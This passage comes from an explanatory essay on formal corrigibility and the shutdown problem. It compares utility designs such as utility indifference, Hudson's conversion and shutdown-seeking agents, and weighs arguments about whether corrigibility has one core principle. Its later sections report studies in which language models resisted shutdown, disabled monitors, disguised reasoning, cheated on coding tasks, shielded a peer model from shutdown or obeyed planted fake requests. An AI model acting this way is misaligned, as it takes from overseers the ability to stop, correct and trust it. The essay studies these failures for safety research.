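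The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh safety. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, so that it can change the sum by at most 20. If every irreversible step loses at least half a point on the fourth head, a weight of 41 on that head is enough to deter such steps. Truthfulness has a weight of 42. In the worst case, acting without approval would let the agent tell the truth instead of lying, avoid an irreversible effect and do much better at its task, for a gain of at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 on those three heads. A weight of 73 on deference is enough to deter this, because acting without approval lowers the weighted sum by 2 × 73 = 146 on that head.

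Nayebi proves that, in a one-step game, every optimal policy of this agent meets Desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it waits for approval even if the human is often wrong, because it is rewarded for waiting itself. The design is meant to escape his result that no single stream of reward can meet all five desiderata. Its weighted sum is still a single number, but the more important change is that this number directly rewards deference and penalizes interference with the switch. The agent therefore violates Thornley's Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

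For tasks with many steps, Nayebi has every new subagent inherit the same five heads, which addresses Desideratum 4. He also bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the heads imperfectly. But the theorem covers only very impatient agents. The proof requires each safety margin to exceed 2M × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now, and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. The reversibility margin is at most the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight, because the three weights above it are larger. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9, and an agent that discounts the next round that heavily would plan poorly.

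The agent is also slow because it must wait for approval before every action. Nayebi suggests ways to measure the five heads in current language models, but says the signals for honesty and reversibility work over the length of a chat and need better data for agents that run for hours.

Benavoli and colleagues rank obedience strictly above the task, and so give up the Archimedean property, which is closely related to von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity axiom. They suggest that language models similarly rank system prompt instructions strictly above user instructions.

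Giving obedience strict priority causes problems under uncertainty. Suppose one plan gives a 99.99 per cent chance of obedience and excellent work, and another gives a 99.991 per cent chance and no work at all. An agent that maximizes the probability of obedience first must choose the second plan. If every action changes that probability slightly, there are never any ties for the task score to break. Finite weights like Nayebi's avoid this problem, but they require the designer to decide how much obedience is worth.

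### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts with almost any goal and converts it into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. The conversion has three steps:

1. Give the agent the option to refuse any update at no cost, so that every action comes in an accepting and a refusing version.
2. Reward each action immediately with a forecast of how well the original goal would do if the agent refused all updates. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.
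3. Pay the accepting version the same amount plus a small bonus, δ.

We can apply this to the earlier delivery agent, which expects to deliver 100 parcels but has a 20 per cent chance of being shut down first, and can disconnect its button at a cost of five parcels:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
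| Leave the button, accept shutdown | 80 | 100 + δ |
| Disconnect the button, refuse shutdown | 95 | 95 |
| Disconnect the button, accept shutdown | 95 | 95 + δ |

Because the agent can refuse a shutdown order without penalty, disconnecting the button would only waste five parcels, so the agent leaves it alone. The bonus then makes accepting the order better than refusing it, so the agent shuts down if someone tells it to.

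The converted agent in effect violates Backward Induction, because it rates its present action using a forecast in which it refuses an update that it will actually accept. Thornley expected an agent without Backward Induction to be hardly useful. Hudson's remains useful because the forecast still covers later steps, even though the agent itself cares only about the next reward.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it gains nothing by tampering with its goal. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard. Under a further assumption about the available actions, any goal that also allows people to interrupt an action midway must reward actions themselves, regardless of their results.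 These theorems rule out many alternatives, but Hudson states that they do not uniquely identify the converted goals.

The experiments so far are small. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when the prompt described the converted goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The models still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of cases. As Hudson intended, the conversion made them accept shutdown without improving their original goal.

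The method discourages interference with updates only if interfering would make the agent do worse at its task. If disconnecting the button freed a battery that let the agent deliver one extra parcel, disconnecting would be worth 101 + δ, and the agent would do it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and may do serious damage before anyone requests an update. An extended version penalizes the agent for creating subagents that are not corrigible, but the designer must already know which actions create them.

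### Shutdown-seeking agents

A designer can also accept the incentive that Desideratum 3 forbids. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) and Goldstein and Robinson (2025) propose giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and having it do useful work as a means to that end. For example, a delivery agent might be able to shut down only after delivering 100 parcels. It would deliver them because doing so helps it achieve its goal, which is the same reason other agents disconnect their shutdown buttons.

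Such an agent obeys a shutdown command and has no reason to prevent one. It needs no correcting term, and it can keep complete preferences and satisfy all of Thornley's conditions. If it finds a way around its task, the direct result is that it stops working. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes the 2016 agent as "suicidal" because it shuts down immediately if it can.

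The agent's usefulness therefore depends on how well its designers can withhold shutdown. If they succeed, the agent may cause or threaten harm to make people press the button, and it would have every reason to continue until someone did. The design suits only systems that can do little damage before they stop.

### A choice that separates two designs

Under both utility indifference and Hudson's conversion, the agent shuts down after a press and won't give up points merely to change the chance of a press. But the two agents respond differently to the coin toss if building the arm loses them 1 point.

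For the agent with utility indifference, watching the coin is worth 5. When it evaluates building the arm, it considers only the cases where nobody presses the button. In those cases the coin has landed heads and the agent gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it builds the arm. Hudson's agent uses a forecast in which it refuses every shutdown, so the arm cannot remove the cases where the coin lands tails. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, so this agent only watches the coin. A harmless relabelling leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so it cannot make these two designs the same.

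The table compares all the designs by the 2015 desiderata.

| Design | What it gives up | Desiderata met | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Option Set Independence | 1, and 5 on one reading | Builds disobedient successors and presses its own button after bad news |
| Holtman's variant | Option Set Independence | All five, in non-hostile universes | Controls only the behaviour that the designer has scored |
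| Goal uncertainty | A known, fixed goal | 1 and 2, if the human is reliable and the model is right | Ignores commands if its model of human values is wrong |
| Same-length preferences | Completeness | 2 and 3, where influence has a cost | May work less well and does not guarantee obedient successors |
| Nayebi's five heads | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one step; 4 by inheritance | Needs constant approval, and the longer guarantee requires extreme impatience |
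| Strict priority for obedience | The Archimedean property | 1 | May prevent the command, or neglect its task for tiny gains in obedience |
| Hudson's conversion | Backward Induction | 1, 2, 3 and 5; 4 with an extension | Disables the button if doing so helps with its task |
| Shutdown-seeking | Desideratum 3 | 1 and 2 | May stop working at once or cause harm to provoke a press |

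## An attempt to derive one formalism from axioms

Agents can satisfy the 2015 desiderata and still behave differently from one another, but stricter conditions can single out one kind of behaviour. The derivation below is an illustration and does not come from the literature. It leads to utility indifference, a design with serious known defects, so deriving a formalism uniquely from axioms does not show that it is good.

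### Three conditions on the utility function

In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, what the agent learns between its first action, a₁, and its final action may include more than the state of the button, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose that the designers impose three conditions on the function U that combines U_N and U_S:

- **Normal operation:** if nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
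- **Shutdown:** if someone presses it, U = k × U_S + m, where k is positive. Both k and m may depend on the first action.
- **Balance:** for every first action, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In symbols, E[U | press; a₁] = E[U | no press; a₁].

The Shutdown condition is less arbitrary than it looks. On its own, k × U_S + m represents the same preferences as U_S, so the condition only requires the agent to have those preferences after a press.

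We can work out the agent's behaviour backwards from its final action. If nobody has pressed the button, it takes the action that scores highest on U_N. If someone has, k and m can no longer change, so it takes the action that scores highest on U_S.

For the first action, let v be the U_N score that the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and let p be the chance of a press. By Balance, the agent also expects v after a press. The first action is therefore worth

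(1 − p) × v + p × v = v.

The agent takes the first action with the highest v. The conditions now determine all its choices except ties, and neither k nor m affects the result.

At least one function meets the conditions. If k is 1, Balance requires m to equal v minus the U_S score the agent expects after a press. This difference is the correcting term in utility indifference, so every agent that meets the conditions behaves like one with utility indifference.

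The value of k remains free. Suppose that the agent's default action is worth 10 without a press, and that U_S awards 3 points for shutting down and 0 for working on:

| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant m | 7 | −5 |
| Shutting down after a press | 3 + 7 = 10 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Working on after a press | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

Both agents shut down, but their utility functions are not related by a positive affine transformation, because k changes the scale only after a press. After a press, an even chance of shutting down or continuing to work is worth 8.5 to the first agent and 2.5 to the second, so only the first would prefer it to a guaranteed 8. The three-step model never offers that choice, so the theorem determines what the agent does in the model but not all of its preferences.

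The three conditions also imply both known defects of utility indifference: the agent builds disobedient successors and presses its own button after bad news. These defects give someone who found all three conditions reasonable grounds to reject at least one.

### Actions that make a press certain

Balance compares an average over cases with a press to an average over cases without one. If an action makes a press impossible, the first average is undefined. This isn't a problem, because the action is then worth v.

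If an action makes a press certain, v is undefined and m can be any number. Suppose the agent can press its own button. One designer might choose m so that pressing it is worth 0, and another so that pressing it is worth 1,000. Both utility functions meet the three conditions wherever they apply, but the first agent keeps working and the second shuts itself down immediately.

We might try to fill the gap by imagining that the button fails one time in a million. The value of pressing it would then be the agent's average U_N score in those failures. If the button fails only during power cuts, when the agent can earn nothing, that average is 0. If it fails only when the factory is running at full speed, the average might be 1,000. Making failures rarer does not bring the two answers closer. The designers must either add a rule for these actions or assume that no action makes a press certain,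 an awkward assumption for an agent that can reach its own button.

### Comparability and Completeness

The derivation gives each outcome a single utility, just as Cox's theorem gives each statement a single plausibility, so the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness. Benavoli and colleagues say that work on the shutdown problem typically assumes a single utility model.

Anyone who wants an agent with preferential gaps can reject this assumption, just as Shafer could reject Cox's first requirement. Thornley's agent, which in Hudson's description compares only histories of the same length, has no preference between an early and a late shutdown, even if its prospects before the late one improve by a parcel. Under Balance, the equality fails as soon as the agent's prospects without a press improve, and m has to rise to restore it. No choice of k and m can therefore give the two agents the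 same preferences, though both may leave the button alone.

### Density and the range of environments

Balance is a strong condition to assume, but we can derive it from a more natural one, that the agent never gives up expected U_N score to change the chance of a press. More exactly, the agent prefers a first action with a higher v to one with a lower v, whatever the chance of a press after each.

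Suppose the utility the agent expects after a press depends only on v, and call it g(v). An action is then worth (1 − p) × v + p × g(v), and Balance holds if g(v) always equals v.

If g(10) were 10.5, we could offer the agent an action with v = 10 that makes a press almost certain, and another with v = 10.2 that makes one very unlikely. The first would be worth nearly 10.5 and the second about 10.2, so the agent would give up 0.2 points to get its button pressed. If g(10) were 9.5, the agent would give up 0.2 points to avoid a press, choosing an action with v = 9.8 and almost no chance of a press over the first action. The same argument works for any difference between g(10) and 10, however small, so the two must be equal.

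This argument works only if the values of actions can be as close together as we like and the chances of a press can be close to 0 and 1. Suppose instead that every first action delivers a known whole number of parcels, and that g(v) = v + 0.5. An action that delivers 10 parcels is then worth between 10 and 10.5, and one that delivers 9 is worth between 9 and 9.5, so the agent never gives up a parcel to influence the button. But when two actions deliver the same number of parcels, it prefers the one more likely to get the button pressed, whereas an agent with utility indifference has no such preference.

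Halpern's finite system relied on the same kind of gap in Cox's theorem. Van Horn closed that gap by requiring universality, and the corresponding requirement here is that the conditions hold across a wide range of environments. A designer who wants one rule for every job can defend this requirement, much as Van Horn defended density for a general logic. It is harder to defend for a robot that will do only one job.

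Balance isn't needed when the agent cannot affect the chance of a press. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proved that if an agent cannot change the probability of an event and receives a fixed reward whenever it happens, the agent behaves exactly as if it thought the event impossible. Any fixed reward for shutting down would therefore produce the same first action as utility indifference, without the correcting term.

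### The forms of F and U

Cox assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" is a function F of two particular numbers. The corrigibility derivation assumes that U equals U_N if the button is not pressed and a rescaled U_S if it is, and includes nothing else. The argument for g(v) = v also assumes that what the agent expects after a press depends only on v.

This is the most serious weakness the derivation shares with Cox's theorem. Cox's choice of inputs has caused little dispute, but the form of U is central to the disagreement about corrigibility. Soares and colleagues themselves thought it possible that no simple combination of this form could meet their desiderata. They also thought the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like theirs.

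Several existing designs violate the conditions. The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* earns points for deference and truthfulness even when nobody presses the button, so it violates Normal operation. So does Hudson's agent, which receives a reward for each action based on a forecast. The robot in the off-switch game violates Balance, because a press is evidence that its plan was bad and so lowers the utility it expects. The proof excludes these designs by assumption, so it gives no reason to think they are mistaken.

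### A second condition that forces a different agent

We could also keep the general form of U but replace Balance, which equalizes two averages, with a condition that requires equality after each possible observation. Under this case-by-case balance, whenever someone presses the button, the best utility available to the agent equals the best U_N score it could still get by ignoring the press. This requires m to depend on the whole observation as well as the first action.

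The new condition also determines all the agent's choices except when options tie. After a press, the agent still follows U_S. Before a press, it takes the first action that would give the highest expected U_N score if it were going to ignore the button. The condition is well defined even when a press is certain, so it avoids the earlier problem of undefined averages.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use this kind of compensation for an agent whose goal changes at a set time. In their example, a robot at a concert venue decides which visitors get a wristband for people over 18, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it simply adds up its scores for the two tasks, it does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per visitor on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. The compensation cancels the gain from future sales, so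 the robot goes back to judging by appearance. However, the robot would lose nothing by deleting the compensation, and Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a slight adjustment to make the arrangement more stable.

The agent behaves differently under the two balance conditions in the coin toss example. Under Balance, it builds the button-pressing arm even if doing so loses it 1 point. Under case-by-case balance, it leaves the arm unbuilt, as Hudson's agent did, because it still counts the cases where the coin lands tails.

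Case-by-case balance has a different fault. Suppose that a press also jams one of the agent's two grippers, so that the most it could earn falls by 4 points even if it ignores the command. The default action is worth 10 points without a press and carries a 50 per cent chance of a press. Tampering is worth 9 points without a press and reduces the chance of a press to 10 per cent.

| Action | Under Balance | Under case-by-case balance |
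|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 |
| Tamper | 9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6 |

The agent now tampers under case-by-case balance but not under Balance. Carey's robot had a related fault because its compensation also depended on how well it expected to do when the button was pressed. Carey suggested setting the compensation to what the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown. The coin toss therefore counts against one condition and the jammed gripper against the other. Both agents will still write disobedient software to gain a point of U_N.

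Some researchers would accept neither condition. Thorstad does not require an agent to avoid causing shutdown requests. If we weaken Balance to require only that the agent expect at least as much utility after a press as without one, m can be as large as we like. The conditions then admit both agents that are indifferent to a press and agents that would go to great lengths to cause one, so the result is no longer unique.

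### Two solutions to one bargaining problem

Economists have a well-known pair of uniqueness theorems that give different answers to the same question. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement. We can plot each possible bargain as a point that gives the first person's utility and then the second's, with (0, 0) for no agreement. Nash assumed that each person's preferences are complete, and that the units of utility are arbitrary. He then required three things of the chosen bargain:

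- **Efficiency:** no other available bargain is better for both people.
- **Symmetry:** if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
- **Independence:** removing bargains that they would not have chosen does not change the choice.

Nash proved that only one rule meets these requirements, which is to choose the bargain with the largest product of the two utilities.

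Suppose the possible bargains form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0). If we double the first person's units, the corners become (0, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The two positions are now interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1), which is (1/2, 1) in the original units. Now suppose the second person can get at most 1. The remaining region has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1) and (1, 0). Since (1/2, 1) is still available, it is still the answer by independence.

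Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also has a unique solution. They replaced independence with monotonicity. Suppose new bargains become available, the second person's best possible result stays the same, and for every amount the second person might receive, the first can get at least as much as before. Monotonicity requires that the first person not end up with less. The same applies with the two people reversed.

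To apply this to the four-cornered region, we begin with a smaller region with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 0). It is symmetric, so the answer is (2/3, 2/3). Adding the bargain (1/2, 1), and mixtures of it with the others, produces the four-cornered region. By monotonicity, neither person can get less than 2/3 in this larger region. No bargain in it gives one person more than 2/3 without giving the other less than 2/3, so the answer stays at (2/3, 2/3).

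Nash's rule would reduce the first person's share from 2/3 to 1/2, although the change only added to what that person could get. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule violates independence because it selects (1/2, 1) in the original triangle but (2/3, 2/3) after some unselected bargains are removed.

*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) defends that kind of move, arguing that independence prevents a solution from reflecting changes in bargaining power. In the example, the second person's best possible result has fallen from 2 to 1, which might reasonably weaken their position. The paper also notes that many researchers have derived Nash's solution without independence, so rejecting an axiom does not always refute a result derived from it. Similarly, the argument for g(v) = v reached utility indifference without assuming Balance.

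### From impossibility to uniqueness in clustering

Clustering algorithms sort data points into groups according to the distances between them. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed three axioms for such an algorithm:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** for every way of grouping the points, some set of distances produces it.
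- **Consistency:** moving points in the same group closer together, and points in different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

Kleinberg proved that no algorithm satisfies all three. By richness, some distances between three villages must put each village in its own group, and others must put all three together. Suppose distances of 10, 10 and 10 km produce separate groups, and distances of 1, 2 and 3 km produce a single group. By scale invariance, 10, 20 and 30 km must also produce a single group. But none of these distances is shorter than in the first case, so consistency requires the villages to remain separate. The same argument works for any other distances.

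Ackerman and Ben-David argued in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the contradiction came largely from Kleinberg's choice of formalism. They applied the axioms to measures that score a grouping rather than to algorithms that choose one. Their version of consistency requires only that tightening the groups and moving them apart does not lower the existing grouping's score, so another grouping may improve more and overtake it. In one of their examples, six groups move into three well-separated pairs. The six groups are as clear as before, but dividing the points into three groups now looks better.

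The revised axioms are consistent, but more than one measure satisfies them. One compares each point's distance to the nearest group centre with its distance to the second nearest. Another divides the longest step needed to link the points within a group by the shortest distance between groups.

Reza Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David later proved a uniqueness theorem by returning to algorithms and fixing the number of groups in advance. Richness then covers only groupings with that number of groups, so the argument about the three villages no longer works. Single linkage is the only algorithm that satisfies this version of richness together with some further axioms. It starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose nearest members are closest together.

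A practical weakness of single linkage is that one distant point can make it miss a clear division. If six villages lie along a road at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 km and we ask for two groups, the algorithm divides them into two groups of three. If we add a village at 100 km and still ask for two groups, it puts the first six together and leaves the new one alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the user wants the groups for, and the uniqueness theorem does not settle it.

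Ackerman and Ben-David also proposed that axioms for a concept nobody has defined should accept the standard examples and exclude clear non-examples. Kleinberg's axioms fail the first requirement, because each one rules out some ordinary clustering method. Ackerman and Ben-David's own first three axioms for quality measures fail the second. They allow a measure that doubles a clustering's score whenever two particular points are in different groups, so they added a fourth axiom, which makes the identity of the points irrelevant.

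The three conditions on U do badly on both tests. They exclude two serious candidates for corrigibility, the off-switch robot and agents with preferential gaps, and they admit an agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin lands tails.

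## Whether corrigibility has a single underlying principle

Balance and case-by-case balance each single out one kind of behaviour, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. If the desiderata all follow from one idea, that idea could help settle such choices. Such an idea would also make an existence proof more likely, because an agent built on it should meet every condition derived from it.

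A uniqueness theorem doesn't need a single underlying idea. May's conditions on voting rules are independent of each other, yet only majority rule meets them all. But when conditions are unrelated, there is little reason to expect that exactly one object will meet them. The published lists of conditions for corrigibility seem to be met by either several agents or none.

### Reasoning as an incomplete agent

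Arbital suggests that corrigibility may have a compact core that aliens would also find if they tried to build a corrigible AI. Humans and aliens might want very different things from their machines, but both could make mistakes in building them and would want to fix those mistakes.

Arbital's candidate for the principle underlying corrigibility is that an agent should see itself as its programmers see it. The programmers think that the agent may contain errors nobody has noticed, and that a strange plan with very high expected utility may be the product of such an error. The agent should believe this too, and let the programmers check for errors.

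The earlier delivery agent calculated that it would do better by disconnecting its shutdown button. An agent that followed Arbital's principle would treat this result as a possible symptom of a faulty goal and report it. It would also repair a broken button, describe its plans honestly and build successors that people can correct, because all of these help the programmers find errors. This single principle would then produce all four signs of corrigibility on the 2015 list.

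This self-doubt is hard to state exactly. If we give the agent a probability distribution over possible goals, it will take the action with the highest average score across them. If we tell it that the right goal depends on the programmers, a sufficiently advanced agent might disassemble them to learn everything about them and then carry on without them. Arbital therefore calls for the agent to doubt its own formula for learning from people, in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

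By Cox's theorem, if the agent assigns a single plausibility to each statement about its possible errors and meets Van Horn's other requirements, those plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities. The agent can then include them in its average like any other probabilities. A formal version of Arbital's principle would therefore have to represent the agent's doubt about itself differently, or give the agent a rule for deferring that does not depend on the average.

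According to Arbital, if nobody can formalize the general principle and check it, designers should still build in specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button and conservative planning, and treat the principle as a second line of defence.

### One concept behind many behaviours

Max Harms, whose formula for empowerment failed, still thinks the informal concept behind it is simple. He argued in 2024 that a corrigible agent regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to help its principal fix those flaws. If its principal asks for coffee, it checks that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind, then brings the coffee.

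Harms expects several familiar properties to follow. The agent would obey orders, because a principal cannot correct an agent that ignores her. It would explain its plans and report its own faults so that she can see what needs correcting. It would also prefer actions that she can easily reverse or stop halfway.

He also considers the possibility that corrigibility is a confused idea, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. He replies that researchers describe what a corrigible agent would do in matching ways, and that something must explain the match. This is some evidence, but the chemists also agreed with each other that charcoal was rich in phlogiston. Researchers who have read the same few papers could likewise share a mistake. Their agreement is also limited, since the published definitions differ on whether a faulty warehouse robot should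 turn on its warning light. Harms has suggested studying how far people's judgements of corrigible behaviour converge. The results would be more persuasive if the people had not read the literature.

### A broad, self-correcting target

Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word to describe an AI system that helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He thinks this needs no special mechanism. A system that cares about what its overseer wants in the short term will turn off when she presses the off button, because she wants it to.

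Christiano also argues that such a system would correct itself over time. Suppose an assistant believes its overseer wants a report every Monday, but she wants it every Friday. If its goal is to do what she wants, it will welcome the correction and want its successors to understand her better than it does, whereas an assistant whose goal is to produce Monday reports will resist correction and build successors that do the same. Many slightly mistaken systems would therefore improve, which is why he calls corrigibility a broad "basin of attraction".

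Harms accepts that an almost corrigible agent may help people make it more corrigible, but he doubts that corrigibility will emerge from a wish to satisfy people. An agent that gives too much weight to its overseer's happiness would do better, by its own mistaken standard, to hide this error, because she would correct it and might end up less happy. Harms therefore wants corrigibility to be the agent's only goal. Christiano replies to such worries that even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they don't want their machines to lie to them.

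If Christiano is right, an exact definition matters less, since designers need only get close enough. He did not expect anyone to find a specification that was both simple and useful in an algorithm. He gave perhaps 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept people can state in advance that helps them analyse AI systems.

In a later discussion, Christiano gave a reason to think the concept has a sharp boundary. A cleaner who has broken a valuable vase can admit it, tidy up without mentioning it, hide the pieces badly, or buy an identical vase and lie convincingly. The owner might rate these 8, 6, 2 and 10 out of 10, with the last rated highest because she never discovers the lie. The two highest ratings go to very different kinds of conduct, with poorly rated conduct between them, so the exact line between honest and dishonest cleaners matters little.

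This is evidence that the distinction is real, but it is also evidence against a unique definition, because many different rules would separate the two groups equally well. Christiano admitted that he could not say mathematically in what sense the groups are disconnected. Another participant doubted that they would stay disconnected for an agent with many more options than a cleaner with a broken vase.

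### Simple to state and hard to obtain

Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he objects that deference conflicts with the way goal-directed thought naturally works. He compares training an agent to defer with taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to answer 555 for 222 + 222. The system may learn the exception, but its general method still gives 444, and the exception is likely to fail on unfamiliar problems.

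*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to problem solving. A capable agent finds ways around obstacles, and its makers' safeguards are obstacles too. Training that makes an agent better at solving problems may therefore also teach it to get around the safeguards.

This objection concerns training more than mathematics. "Choose each digit with equal probability" is a simple rule, but people find it hard to produce random digits. Likewise, a uniqueness theorem for corrigibility could exist even if trained agents tended to drift away from the property it described.

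The mathematical part of Yudkowsky's case contrasts deference with expected utility maximization. He regards a simple utility function as a natural shape for thought, and many researchers have cited coherence theorems in support of that view. Deference has no comparable support. But Thornley found that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximize expected utility, which makes the contrast less sharp.

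Failed attempts to formalize corrigibility are better evidence. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that if correctable agents had a natural design, we might expect simple models to reflect it. Researchers held workshops on how an agent could let people switch it from one utility function to another. Nobody found a really good answer, though the participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. The text concedes that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. The failures are also stronger evidence about agents that combine two utility functions than about agents with preferential gaps.

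The text gives a good reason to keep looking for a single principle. The existing desiderata for corrigibility may be instances of an unknown principle, as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 are instances of addition. Someone who knows only those two sums cannot easily design a training set for addition, or test whether a system has learned it.

### Whether the desiderata are a grab-bag

A sceptic could say that the list has no underlying principle and merely collects what people want from an agent with a shutdown button. The example of the agent with utility indifference seems to support this view, because that agent shuts down on command but builds successors that will not.

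That example shows only that obedience does not imply obedient successors. One principle could still imply all the desiderata even if none of them implied the rest, just as one infection can cause both a fever and a cough, though each can occur without the other.

The larger difficulty is that the compact core seems to contradict parts of the list. Desideratum 3 forbids an agent from causing a button press, but an agent that wants to help its makers correct it should tell them about a fault even if they will then press the button. Desideratum 5 requires the agent to maximize U_N in all other respects, but Arbital's agent would pause over a plan that scored unusually well and ask someone to check it. A theorem based on the core would therefore start from a revised list, and might exclude designs that satisfy the 2015 version.

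### What behaviour can show about a definition

A mathematical definition specifies which agents count as corrigible, so a model that resists shutdown fails the definition but is not evidence that the definition is wrong. Similarly, someone who rates "rain and cancellation" as more likely than "rain" has made a mistake but has not refuted the product rule.

Models' behaviour is more direct evidence of whether the desiderata have one source. If a single disposition produced obedience, honesty and care for safety measures, models that show more of one trait should tend to show more of the others. But this correlation might also come from training, since companies train the same models to be both obedient and honest. A lack of correlation would not settle the question either, because a model may have learned the principle only partly.

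A better experiment would train a model on one desideratum alone and measure whether the others improved. Testing Harms's proposal to make corrigibility a model's only goal would also be informative, but when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms, essentially no training runs, benchmarks or papers had done so.

### Shutdown during unfinished work

In the shutdown tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, as Thorstad describes them, the thirteen models used a command to fetch maths problems one at a time. Partway through, they were told that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

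A simple instruction to comply with shutdown almost eliminated resistance in GPT-5 and o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in most trials. It resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad points out that the researchers tested a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

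Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work first. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
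| It might receive a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did. A critic replied that the models had still reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, and that a clear instruction had outweighed this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers answered that the reasoning concerned only the task and was not evidence of a general drive to survive.

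Both sides describe something close to the delivery agent, which has no separate goal of surviving. That agent would also pass the test in the table's last row, because it would gain nothing by staying on after delivering every parcel. Perfect compliance in that test therefore cannot distinguish a corrigible agent from one that has finished its task. The other rows cannot single out a formalism either, since several of the designs proposed so far would shut down when told to.

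Unfinished work may not explain every case of a model interfering with shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a history of good relations with. The prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. The 2015 list covers an agent and the systems it builds, but not its peers. A principle of helping people keep control of AI systems would cover all three.

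### Genuine and planted requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from their trusted operator.

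Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second set, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. In about 61 per cent of the failures on those sessions, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, the model Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked to postpone shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair.

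The researchers also ran tests without the signature check and planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
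| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to stop for an impostor. How readily a model trusts unsigned text could explain both results. The comparison is rough because the planted requests used only one of the six wordings. But it points to a case the formal definitions do not cover, in which an agent has to work out who is giving the order.

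ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to make one. The results therefore cannot show whether models that obey shutdown commands also refrain from preventing them.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

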